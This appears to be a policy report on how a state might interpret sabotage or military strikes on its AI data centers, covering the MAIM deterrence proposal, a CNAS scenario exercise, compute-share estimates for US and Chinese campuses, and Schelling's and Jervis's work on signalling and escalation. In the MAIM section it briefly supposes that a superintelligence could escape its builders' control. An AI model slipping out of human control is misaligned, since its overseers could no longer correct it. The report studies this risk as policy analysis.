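# How States May Read Strikes on AI Computing: Slowing AI Training or Attacking National Power

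## Why a strike on AI training might be read as an attack on national power

Strikes on AI computing are attacks, by sabotage, hacking or weapons, on the chips, data centers and electricity that a rival state uses to build and run artificial intelligence. Since 2025, several American strategists have discussed them as a way to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead. The narrowest aim is to slow the training of the most advanced models and leave the rest of the country alone. But the computers that train those models also do work for companies, ministries and armed forces, so the targeted state may conclude that the attacker is trying to destroy its national power, and respond on that basis.

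No state has openly attacked a rival's data centers to slow its AI. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the first deliberate attack on private data centers according to The Intercept (2026), but Iran was retaliating in a war already under way. Any judgment about how a target would react must therefore rest on the facilities themselves, what strategists and officials have written, and past cases that are only partly similar.

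### What the buildings do

In the AI field, "compute" means the computing capacity provided by specialised chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes it as chips in massive data centers that supply the power to train, enhance and deploy advanced models. Training and deploying models are different jobs, but the same kind of hardware can do both.

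An AI model is a very large file of numbers. To train one, engineers start with nearly random numbers and have chips process enormous amounts of text, code and images. At each step, the chips compare the model's prediction with the correct answer and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips need fast links between them because each chip's corrections have to reach the others.

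Inference is running the finished model. When a user asks a question, a software agent books a shipment, or an analyst submits a batch of satellite pictures, chips load the model and compute a response. This continues for as long as anyone uses the model. For the country attacked, a strike on chips used for training means losing a model it does not have yet, while a strike on chips used for inference means losing a service people are already using.

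These halls are grouped on campuses, where data center buildings share a site, power and cooling. The largest planned campuses need about as much electricity as a big city. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, lists an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana among the projects in development, along with a proposal in rural Utah for a campus with its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Such sites have dedicated power and transmission lines, and the data centers driving this construction support both training and inference. The institute expects the campuses to become national strategic assets that need defending, and does not limit this to the parts that train new models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers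 overseas* (2026) similarly describes the choice of where to build frontier AI infrastructure as increasingly strategic and no longer merely commercial.

### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

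The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. A state that had one to itself might outclass all its rivals or might lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten everyone else's survival. Rival governments would foresee this and sabotage the project before it was complete. The leading state knows this, so it has a reason not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, though critics doubt it would work so well.

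*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible interventions as an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers and the power plants that feed them. What the target loses also changes at each step. Espionage interrupts nothing. Covert sabotage of a training run might set the target back some months, and its engineers may blame a bug. An overt cyberattack on a data center can also stop whatever else is running there. A strike on a power plant cuts off everything on the same supply, so little of the damage is specific to AI training.

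Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage under MAIM is preventive. It aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, before any attack by that rival is imminent. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's 2025 review of the writing on MAIM, lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons to doubt the theory ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). An AI project grows gradually, with a few more chips and a somewhat longer training run each time, so it may involve no single event as distinct as a nuclear strike. A government whose computing campus is attacked may therefore sincerely feel that it was only continuing what it had been doing all year.

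Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recasts the argument as three claims, with China as the attacker and the United States as the target. First, China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Second, China would therefore attack and set American AI back by at least six months. Third, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim about a 70 percent chance and each of the others about 60 percent if the claims before it hold, so the chance that all three hold is roughly one in four. These are one analyst's rough estimates. The target's interpretation matters to the third claim, which requires the American government to decide, after its data centers are damaged, that it can accept what the attacker wants. Delaney notes that the same logic applies if the two countries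 change places, or if Russia replaces China.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a targeted state reason to read a strike on AI training as an attack on its national power. It holds that AI chips may come to define a nation's power, and alongside MAIM it advises states to strengthen their economies and armed forces through AI. A state that took this advice would rely, for both its economy and its military, on the same kind of hardware that its rivals were threatening to disable. The paper suggests measures to keep sabotage from escalating, but those measures would have to restrain states that, on the paper's own advice, depend on AI chips for their strength.

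Similar views appear in both the United States and China. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations, partly through the resources that support national power. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing calls AI a foundational technology with major economic, military and geopolitical implications, and adds, "No major power wants to fall behind." The text also argues for dialogue about shared risks, so it is hardly hawkish, but it still starts from the premise that a country's place in the world is tied to its place in AI.

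### From a paper to a planning exercise

Stopping a rival's AI by force remains part of the policy debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in late August 2026, examines how the United States and China would compete if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were imminent or already existed. AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. The author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program.

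One of the CNAS report's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. This stops short of recommending an attack. Another recommendation is to have diplomatic channels with allies and with China that include AGI on the agenda. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of similar exercises at the RAND research institute, in which participants work through an acute AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser.

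Much of the press coverage ignored that gap. The headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) is phrased as an order to attack and attributed to an unnamed former Obama administration official. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Stokes as calling for readiness drills that extend to strikes. The stronger versions have some basis, because Stokes discusses force in the body of the report. Wilkins quotes him on how a state that had fallen behind might try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes calling one option, apparently military strikes, the most dangerous and the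 most likely to lead to war. This evidence suggests that Stokes wants Washington to decide in advance whether and how it would intervene, with strikes among the possibilities.

Chinese coverage was blunter. The title of an article on the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), says that an American think tank has proposed attacking Chinese data centers and calls this utterly reckless. The article describes the proposal as turning a technological hypothesis into a reason to attack China's civilian infrastructure and pushing technological competition to the brink of a hot war. The full text, which 华侨网 (2026) also carried, says the options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. It quotes an American critic, the arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. It also acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government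 decision.

Stokes wrote about the imagined strike as a way to stop AGI, but the Chinese writer in Guancha immediately raised civilian infrastructure. Guancha does not speak for Beijing, and a news article about a proposal is weak evidence of what a cabinet would think during an actual strike.

### Two readings of one strike

Delaney writes that China might hold back partly because AI infrastructure is closely integrated into economic and military power, so "an attack may be ...". He offers no case or data for this claim, so it still needs testing. But it distinguishes what the attacker wants from what the target believes the attacker wants, which are easy to confuse.

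On the **limited reading**, the target's government believes that the attacker wants only to slow frontier training, while on the **broad reading**, it believes that the attacker wants to weaken or dominate the state as a whole. Either belief can be mistaken. The government can attribute broad aims to an attacker that has a narrow one, and an attacker with sweeping aims might, for a while, benefit from the government's belief that its aims are limited.

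Suppose a data center campus has ten halls. Two are training a new model, and the other eight run finished models for hospitals, banks and the defense ministry. An attacker knocks out the power supply that all ten share and announces that it only wanted to stop the training. The target's ministers can confirm that the training has stopped, but also that the hospitals and the defense ministry's analysts have lost their software. They can't tell from the damage alone which of these losses the attacker wanted and which it merely accepted.

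The target will also accept the limited reading only if the attacker's stated motive makes sense to it. Stokes finds that AGI is a guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not for China's AI community, and may never become one there. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. If the leadership in Beijing shares that doubt, an American claim that "we had to stop your AGI" would sound like a pretext, and officials would look for another motive. The attacker's own conduct would matter too. Delaney expects that a state which sabotaged its rival's AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, and that a state willing to accept limits itself would find its rival more willing to bargain.

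Even a target that fully accepts the limited reading may react strongly. States would slow a rival's frontier training because of the power that the finished models might bring. MAIM presents sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance, and Stokes's list of ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries includes economic growth and new military capabilities. So an attacker who says "we only wanted to stop the training" is in effect admitting that it wanted to limit the other country's future strength. The target might believe the attacker and still find that intolerable. The limited reading leaves more room for a settlement than the broad one, but it doesn't guarantee restraint.

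However, Delaney points out that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms. This suggests that the lower levels of escalation may not be read as an attack on national power. He also thinks that escalating gradually could show where the attacker's limits lie and leave time to negotiate. And he expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive lead in AI, so a settlement in which both countries remain great powers would give Washington most of what it wants. That last argument works only if Washington believes such a settlement is available. A government that sees the strikes as an attack on national power has little reason to believe this, since it would expect giving way over AI to invite further demands.

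An assessment of how a state would interpret a particular strike has to begin with what the facility does for that state at the time of the attack, besides training new models. The next and harder step is to judge what the target's government would infer about the attacker's aims from the pattern of damage, its existing beliefs, and what the attacker says and does next. Such reasoning can support almost any conclusion, so it needs checking against what governments concluded when somebody attacked their power grids, nuclear sites or data centers, or cut off their supply of chips. The assessment should turn last to narrower targeting, which means choosing targets, means or damage to disrupt frontier training while affecting other uses of compute as little as possible, and to whether the target's government would notice the restraint and believe it.

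## Listing what the same computing capacity does for the economy, the armed forces and intelligence

After a strike on a computing campus, the first reports to the target's government would list what had stopped working. Anyone trying to predict that government's reaction can draw up much the same list in advance.

The list starts with the physical layers, because each can have different users. Chips serve whoever owns or rents them. The campus may house other tenants who share its cooling and network connections. Its power supply may also feed a city, or may serve only the campus if the operator has built its own plant. For every function that depends on one of these layers, the assessor should record who uses it, whether they rely on it now or only expect to, how soon another site could take over, and how good the evidence is.

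On the imagined ten-hall campus, the list of present uses includes a bank's customer service software and the defense ministry's image analysis. If the bank can switch suppliers within an hour but the ministry would need months, the ministry's entry matters far more. The half-trained model also belongs on the list, as an expected future use.

American law offers a rough threshold for deciding which entries concern the state as a whole. It defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI as a sector meets this definition and that the president should designate it as critical infrastructure. A single campus is less likely to meet it, because the country loses a function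 only if no other campus can take it over.

### The economy, now and later

Spending figures are widely available but easy to misread. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion during the year. By October, the four companies planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

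That doubling means the spending added roughly 0.7 of a percentage point to the size of the economy over the whole period of the rise, not each year, and less once statisticians subtract imported chips and servers. Epoch AI calls the construction boom a leading driver of growth in US private investment. But none of this measures what the country would lose if a campus stopped operating, because last year's construction stays in last year's GDP and rebuilding would add to next year's.

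Companies are spending this much because they expect much larger revenues later. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of five American companies (the four above and Oracle) was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a growing consensus in Washington and other capitals that the country leading in advanced AI will make scientific breakthroughs first and gain military, intelligence and economic strength from them. Egan also expects the advantage to grow, since a country with more compute can run more of the experiments that improve the next generation of models. Estimating how much of that future strength a country would lose with a training run is close to guesswork, and a cabinet angered by a strike has no reason to choose a low estimate.

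Government and business already depend on AI, but unevenly. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, as ARI reports, and the border agency uses it to analyze crossing patterns. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications at least several times a week. Power companies use AI for grid maintenance, and about half of professional programmers used AI tools daily in 2025. But an MIT study from the same year, cited by ARI, found that only 5 percent of the organisations surveyed had brought a company-grade generative AI tool into production. Adoption has grown since, so older surveys probably understate current reliance.

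Some uses of AI also have little to do with the new campuses. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and scoring card payments in 2014 did not take a gigawatt of electricity. A bank's fraud system belongs on the list only if the bank has since moved that work onto the chips in question.

Cloud companies rent out ordinary computing as well as AI chips. In March 2026, a strike hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay and that online banking also stopped. Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf had already interrupted banking and consumer services there. Payroll and online banking don't need AI chips. But if an operator keeps ordinary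 servers and AI chips on one site, or runs them from one power supply, an attack on the AI chips can also disrupt payroll and banking.

Most users of AI are ordinary people and businesses. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between serving them and research and development, which had taken the larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So even at a company whose stated goal is AGI, about half of the compute ran services whose loss customers would notice the same day.

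### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

The best-documented American case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps officers combine data from many sources and make decisions, including about targets. In 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established program with its own place in the defense budget, so that it could eventually become part of command and control across the services. According to ARI, American forces have already used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. The CIA reportedly uses AI to help analyze foreign states' intentions and capabilities, and its deputy director has said that the agency recently produced its first intelligence report written autonomously by AI.

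Officials have noticed how much they now rely on outside suppliers. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, on his alarm during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He had asked himself what would happen if the software went down in the next war and left American troops at risk. Michael was worried about a supplier's restrictions, but destroying the servers that run the software would also leave troops without it. In the same article, the retired Air Force general David Deptula argues that Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers proved that such infrastructure is an extension of national power. Deptula was arguing for more data centers, which gave him a reason to put the point strongly. Even so, a senior American military figure has stated the broad reading before anyone has attacked a data center in the United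 States.

The Pentagon buys cloud services from companies that also serve the public. The Intercept describes Amazon, Google and Meta as eager partners of the American military. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), experts warned that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose, particularly in wartime. This evidence doesn't show which building hosts Maven or any other system, so it supports an entry for the American cloud as a whole much more strongly than an entry for one campus.

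Ukraine has gone furthest in running a war on commercial technology. Its Delta system is decision-support software of the same kind as Maven, and several of its ministries, including defense, use Palantir's products. CSIS credits part of Ukraine's resilience to its decision to move data to cloud locations inside the country and abroad. A state that has done this can keep its systems running after losing a data center, so the list should record where the copies are, as far as anyone can establish, as well as what the army uses.

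China says much less about systems in service, so researchers study what its military tries to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Each request describes a product and invites companies to bid. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection, translated them with a language model, and reviewed a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese originals.

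The requests covered every domain of warfare. Some were for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles, and many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign that they were for experiments and prototypes. The study leaves out classified purchases and does not count requests by task, because many documents were too vague to sort. It is good evidence of what the PLA wants from AI, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA would lose if its computing capacity were struck now.

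Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, found in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that PLA units most commonly tried to get American chips by buying them directly. One laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. A few units wanted to rent computing time instead. A July 2024 request sought 10 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for one hour) on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. John Costello, a former White House cyber official now at the data company WireScreen, also found military buyers turning to middlemen and to firms that sell computing as a service.

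When the PLA rents computing capacity, its work could run in the same data hall as civilian work. How often that happens is unknown. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from public documents. Nvidia thinks that use is trivial. Its spokesman, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, objected that advanced AI systems usually run on at least a hundred thousand chips, while the procurement papers show a minuscule number.

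The PLA may depend more heavily on finished models. It has requested systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial companies, for work ranging from translation to controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. Most of the compute-related documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed concerned equipment for the buyer's own premises. A unit that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own server would keep that model if an attack destroyed the campus that trained it, but would lose the better model it expected next year.

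A strike on a Chinese training campus might therefore do little immediate harm to the PLA, but Beijing might still see it as a military attack. McFaul and Bresnick themselves argue, in support of export controls, that slowing China's frontier AI will ultimately hamper its armed forces. A Chinese official could quote that passage as evidence of what Americans hope to gain from slowing Chinese training. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, published by IAPS, where Delaney works, goes further and calls it unfeasible to separate China's commercial buyers of AI chips from its military. An attacker whose own analysts write this way will find it hard to claim that its target was purely civilian.

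Inference also supplies cyber capability, both for breaking into a rival's systems and for repairing weaknesses in one's own.

### The United States and China compared

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) located about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are based on where the machines are, but customers can rent many of them remotely, so a Chinese company's work may run in another country. Public estimates for China are especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official Chinese data that put the country's total at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). That total uses a different numerical precision from Epoch AI's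 estimates, so the two can't be compared without conversion.

Ownership of AI compute in the United States is private and highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies own most of China's chips too, but the state has more influence over where they go. It also runs a national program called East Data, West Computing to build the country's capacity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centers in China in 2023, alongside hundreds of large data centers.

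A government would probably react almost as strongly to the loss of a company's computing center as to the loss of a state-planned one. CSIS' commentary recommends that Washington announce a policy of treating an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, and that it respond with decisive force the first time that policy is tested. Five companies hold most of the country's AI chips, which makes them easy to see as national assets regardless of who owns their shares.

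The United States and China differ more in their aims for AI computing than in who owns it. Stokes found that AGI guides Silicon Valley but not China's AI community. Consistent with that, Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services, which is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" program. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. But if Chan is right about the policymakers, Beijing would see the destruction of a Chinese campus to prevent AGI as the destruction of part of an industrial program. If China said it had struck an American campus to prevent AGI, that explanation would at least match what American AI companies say about their own goals. Chan is describing goals, though, and the chips in either country may be used for something else on a given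 day.

The side with less compute loses a larger share of it from the same physical damage. If the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, losing one unit removes about 1.3 percent of American capacity but 6.7 percent of China's. China would also need longer to replace the chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Imports could help, but they depend on American export controls.

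An economy that runs more of its daily business on AI could suffer more from losing 2 percent of its compute than another would from losing 5 percent. The United States has more compute partly because its companies have found more paying uses for it, so the percentages alone don't show which government would be hurt more.

### One campus as a share of national capacity

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated its IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware excluding cooling, at about 946 megawatts. By late November, the estimate had risen to 1,246 megawatts, the most of any known AI data center.

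Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profiles a Chinese counterpart, a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts. Megawatts are a poor basis for comparing it with Colossus 2 in Memphis, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI therefore also uses H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 1,475,000 H100s, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt, and Horinger to about 81,000, or fewer than 500 per megawatt.

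The national totals take some arithmetic:

1. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the rest are similar, all 99 together have about 17 million.
2. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute. That makes the world total about 37 million.
3. With the shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States has about 28 million and China about 5.6 million.

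The world total is at least plausible. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives 20.2 million for the end of March, so the total would have had to grow by more than 80% in eight months. Colossus 2 more than doubled over the same period.

These shares are each site's computing capacity divided by each country's total. The American sites' shares of the Chinese total and Horinger's share of the American total are hypothetical, and show what a loss of that size would mean to the other country.

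| Size of the loss | H100-equivalents | Share of US capacity | Share of Chinese capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts | 1,112,000 | 4% | 20% |
| Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 | 5% | 26% |
| Huawei Horinger at 170 megawatts | 81,000 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Colossus 2, the largest American campus, holds about 5 percent of American AI capacity, and Horinger, a large Chinese campus, holds about 1.4 percent of China's. A loss of any given size would take a larger share of China's capacity than of America's. But China depends less on Horinger than the United States does on Colossus 2, because no Chinese site is as large as the American one.

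These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for its coverage runs from 30 to 79 percent, and that uncertainty alone puts Colossus 2's share anywhere from 3 to 9 percent and Horinger's from 1 to 2.5 percent. The estimate of any one site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If the smaller tracked sites have older chips than the top five, both national totals are too high and both shares too low. The split between the countries dates from spring 2025 and may have shifted. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that a single revision on November 6 lowered the estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The fivefold difference in the share of national capacity that an equal loss would remove is more reliable than the other figures, because it depends only on the split between the two countries and not on the world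 total.

Losing a share of the country's computing capacity would also affect some uses more than others. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as the site's users, so the damage would fall first on those companies and their customers. Other data centers might be able to take on some of the work. Epoch AI notes that AI data centers typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. The slack across the country nominally exceeds all of Colossus 2's capacity, but it is scattered among competitors, and an intelligence agency can't move classified work to whichever server is free.

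### Common errors

Most data centers store files, run websites and process payments on ordinary servers, though people often treat them all as AI data centers. The United States had nearly 3,000 new data centers under construction or planned in late 2025, according to Axios, whereas Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites hold close to half of the world's AI compute. The two kinds can share a site. At Horinger, land clearing began in three zones, but Epoch AI finds AI-scale cooling in only two. An analyst who ignores the difference will understate an AI campus's share of national computing by counting all data centers, or overstate its importance by crediting it with everything the country does in them.

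Planned capacity belongs on the list only as expected future value, because it runs no software today. That value may still matter a great deal to a government that is counting on it for growth. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 campus projects of over 100 megawatts that companies have announced since early 2021. Some will shrink or never open. The eleven-gigawatt project in Texas that the Modern War Institute mentions would be nearly nine times the size of Colossus 2 today. According to one report, Horinger will grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI saw only three AI buildings in operation there in August.

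Outsiders often don't know which work runs where. Satellite pictures and permits show a building's size and equipment but rarely its tenants, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement between an AI company and its cloud host is often secret. After the strikes in the Gulf, The Intercept could not establish whether the damaged Amazon sites had been doing military work, civilian work or both. Tenants also change. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, and Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Even when the tenant stays the same, engineers can switch many chips from training to inference.

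Intelligence agencies may know more than satellite analysts about what the chips run. But the target country's senior officials may at first know little more than anyone else, particularly in the United States, where private companies decide what runs on their chips. On the first day, officials might have to judge the attack from a list of failed services and phone calls to the companies.

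## Working out what a government infers about aims from what was hit

Once officials in the target country knew which services had failed, they would try to work out what the attacker wanted. Scholars of strategy have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons. They generally agree that a government can recognise restraint in an enemy, but the conditions they describe are hard to meet when the target is a computing campus.

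### Limits that an enemy can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how two sides that cannot talk may still settle on the same limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes an informal experiment in which people imagined commanding one of two armies on a map. Each commander had to choose a line for their troops without consulting the other, and a clash followed if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Of the 22 people commanding one army, 14 drew their line along the river. Across both armies, the 15 people who did not choose the river drew 14 different lines.

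Schelling concluded that limits reached without full negotiation have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War could keep to "no gas" because the rule was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the United States used no nuclear weapons, and Schelling thought a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to maintain.

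Two hostile governments could both see whether anyone was keeping to a rule of "no attacks on data centers". A promise to strike only data centers that train the most capable models also limits the choice of targets, but it is less clear, much as a rule permitting some use of poison gas is less clear than a ban. It leaves open how large a training run has to be, and whether a hall counts if it trains a model this month and serves customers the next. The attacker may have precise answers, but the target can't work them out from the damage.

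Another of Schelling's experiments suggests that extra information can drown out a subtle signal and leave only a cruder one. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most participants settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. On the ten-hall campus, an attacker might carefully disable only the two training halls. But the government would learn of this along with outage reports, rumors and a falling stock market, and the easiest message to pick up would be the crude one, that a foreign power had attacked the country.

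A strike on a rival's territory also breaks a more obvious limit before the target can notice any finer one. In passages from *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling observes that "limited war" had usually meant a war that left the two main adversaries' homelands alone. He thought restraint could continue past that point, and he took seriously Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's 1962 proposal that even a major attack on an enemy's homeland might spare its cities. He also thought that limits gain strength with time, as the rule against using nuclear weapons did after Korea. A rule about sparing inference would have no such history the first time an attacker relied on it.

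In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson called American strikes on North Vietnam "limited and fitting", and nearly all the senators on the two responsible committees approved. Schelling pointed out that the enemy's judgment mattered most, because the North Vietnamese would make the next move. By the same reasoning, the target government's view of whether a strike on a data center is narrow matters more than the view of the planner's colleagues.

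These ideas grew out of the Cold War. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) returns to Schelling to ask what the American experience with nuclear weapons can teach about newer technologies. One difference is that the use of a nuclear weapon would be obvious to everyone, while outsiders often can't tell whether a building full of chips is training an AI model or running one.

### What the government already believes

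Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used this problem to explain how governments that want only security can still threaten each other. He argued that the problem is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

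AI computing does badly on that last condition, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and AI is used throughout both sectors. A state watching a rival build a data-center campus can't tell whether it will serve factories or weapons. If the campus is attacked, the rival has the same trouble telling which of the two the attacker meant to hit.

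When the evidence fits two explanations, people rely on what they already think. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis used many examples to argue that leaders fit new information into their existing beliefs. He also found that they tend to see a rival's behavior as more unified and better planned than it is. If malware meant for a training cluster accidentally spreads to a hospital network, officials who already distrust the attacker are likely to conclude that hitting the hospitals was deliberate.

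Karl Mueller, who has written for RAND on preventive war, warns in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe that reputations change slowly. Foreign audiences can almost always find some action or statement that fits their suspicions, and when actions and statements conflict, Mueller expects the actions to count for more. He adds that if a rival can trace preventive action against its military capabilities, including its military AI, it may take the action as a sign that the attacker is preparing for war.

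The target's existing beliefs can also help the attacker. If the attacking government had spent years warning about AGI and had accepted limits on its own projects, its record would at least be consistent with a narrow aim.

### Damage to systems the attacker had no interest in

A strike can also threaten something vital without the attacker intending it. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on this danger, is about how ordinary operations in a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could have nuclear side effects. NATO would attack Soviet air defenses to protect its own aircraft, but some of the air defense radars also helped to warn Moscow of a nuclear attack. Western navies hunting submarines might sink some that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would see their nuclear deterrent shrinking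 and would not know whether NATO intended it.

Strategists call the underlying condition entanglement. A Carnegie Endowment study by Russian and Chinese teams applies the term to missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and conventional threats to nuclear command systems. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) focused on command, arguing that conventional weapons increasingly threaten satellites and other dual-use communication and intelligence systems, many of them far from any battlefield. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) argued that the risk arises because an attack on a shared command system during a conventional war also weakens nuclear command, whatever the attacker intended.

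Acton's best-known example involves American early-warning satellites. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he explains that Russia might attack them so its conventional missiles could get past defenses in Europe. To Washington, the attack would look like preparation for nuclear war. The 2018 article, *Escalation through Entanglement*, calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning" and adds another, the "damage-limitation window", in which a government may believe no nuclear attack is coming but still worry that it is losing the systems it would need to limit the harm if one came later. It therefore feels pressure to act while it still has them.

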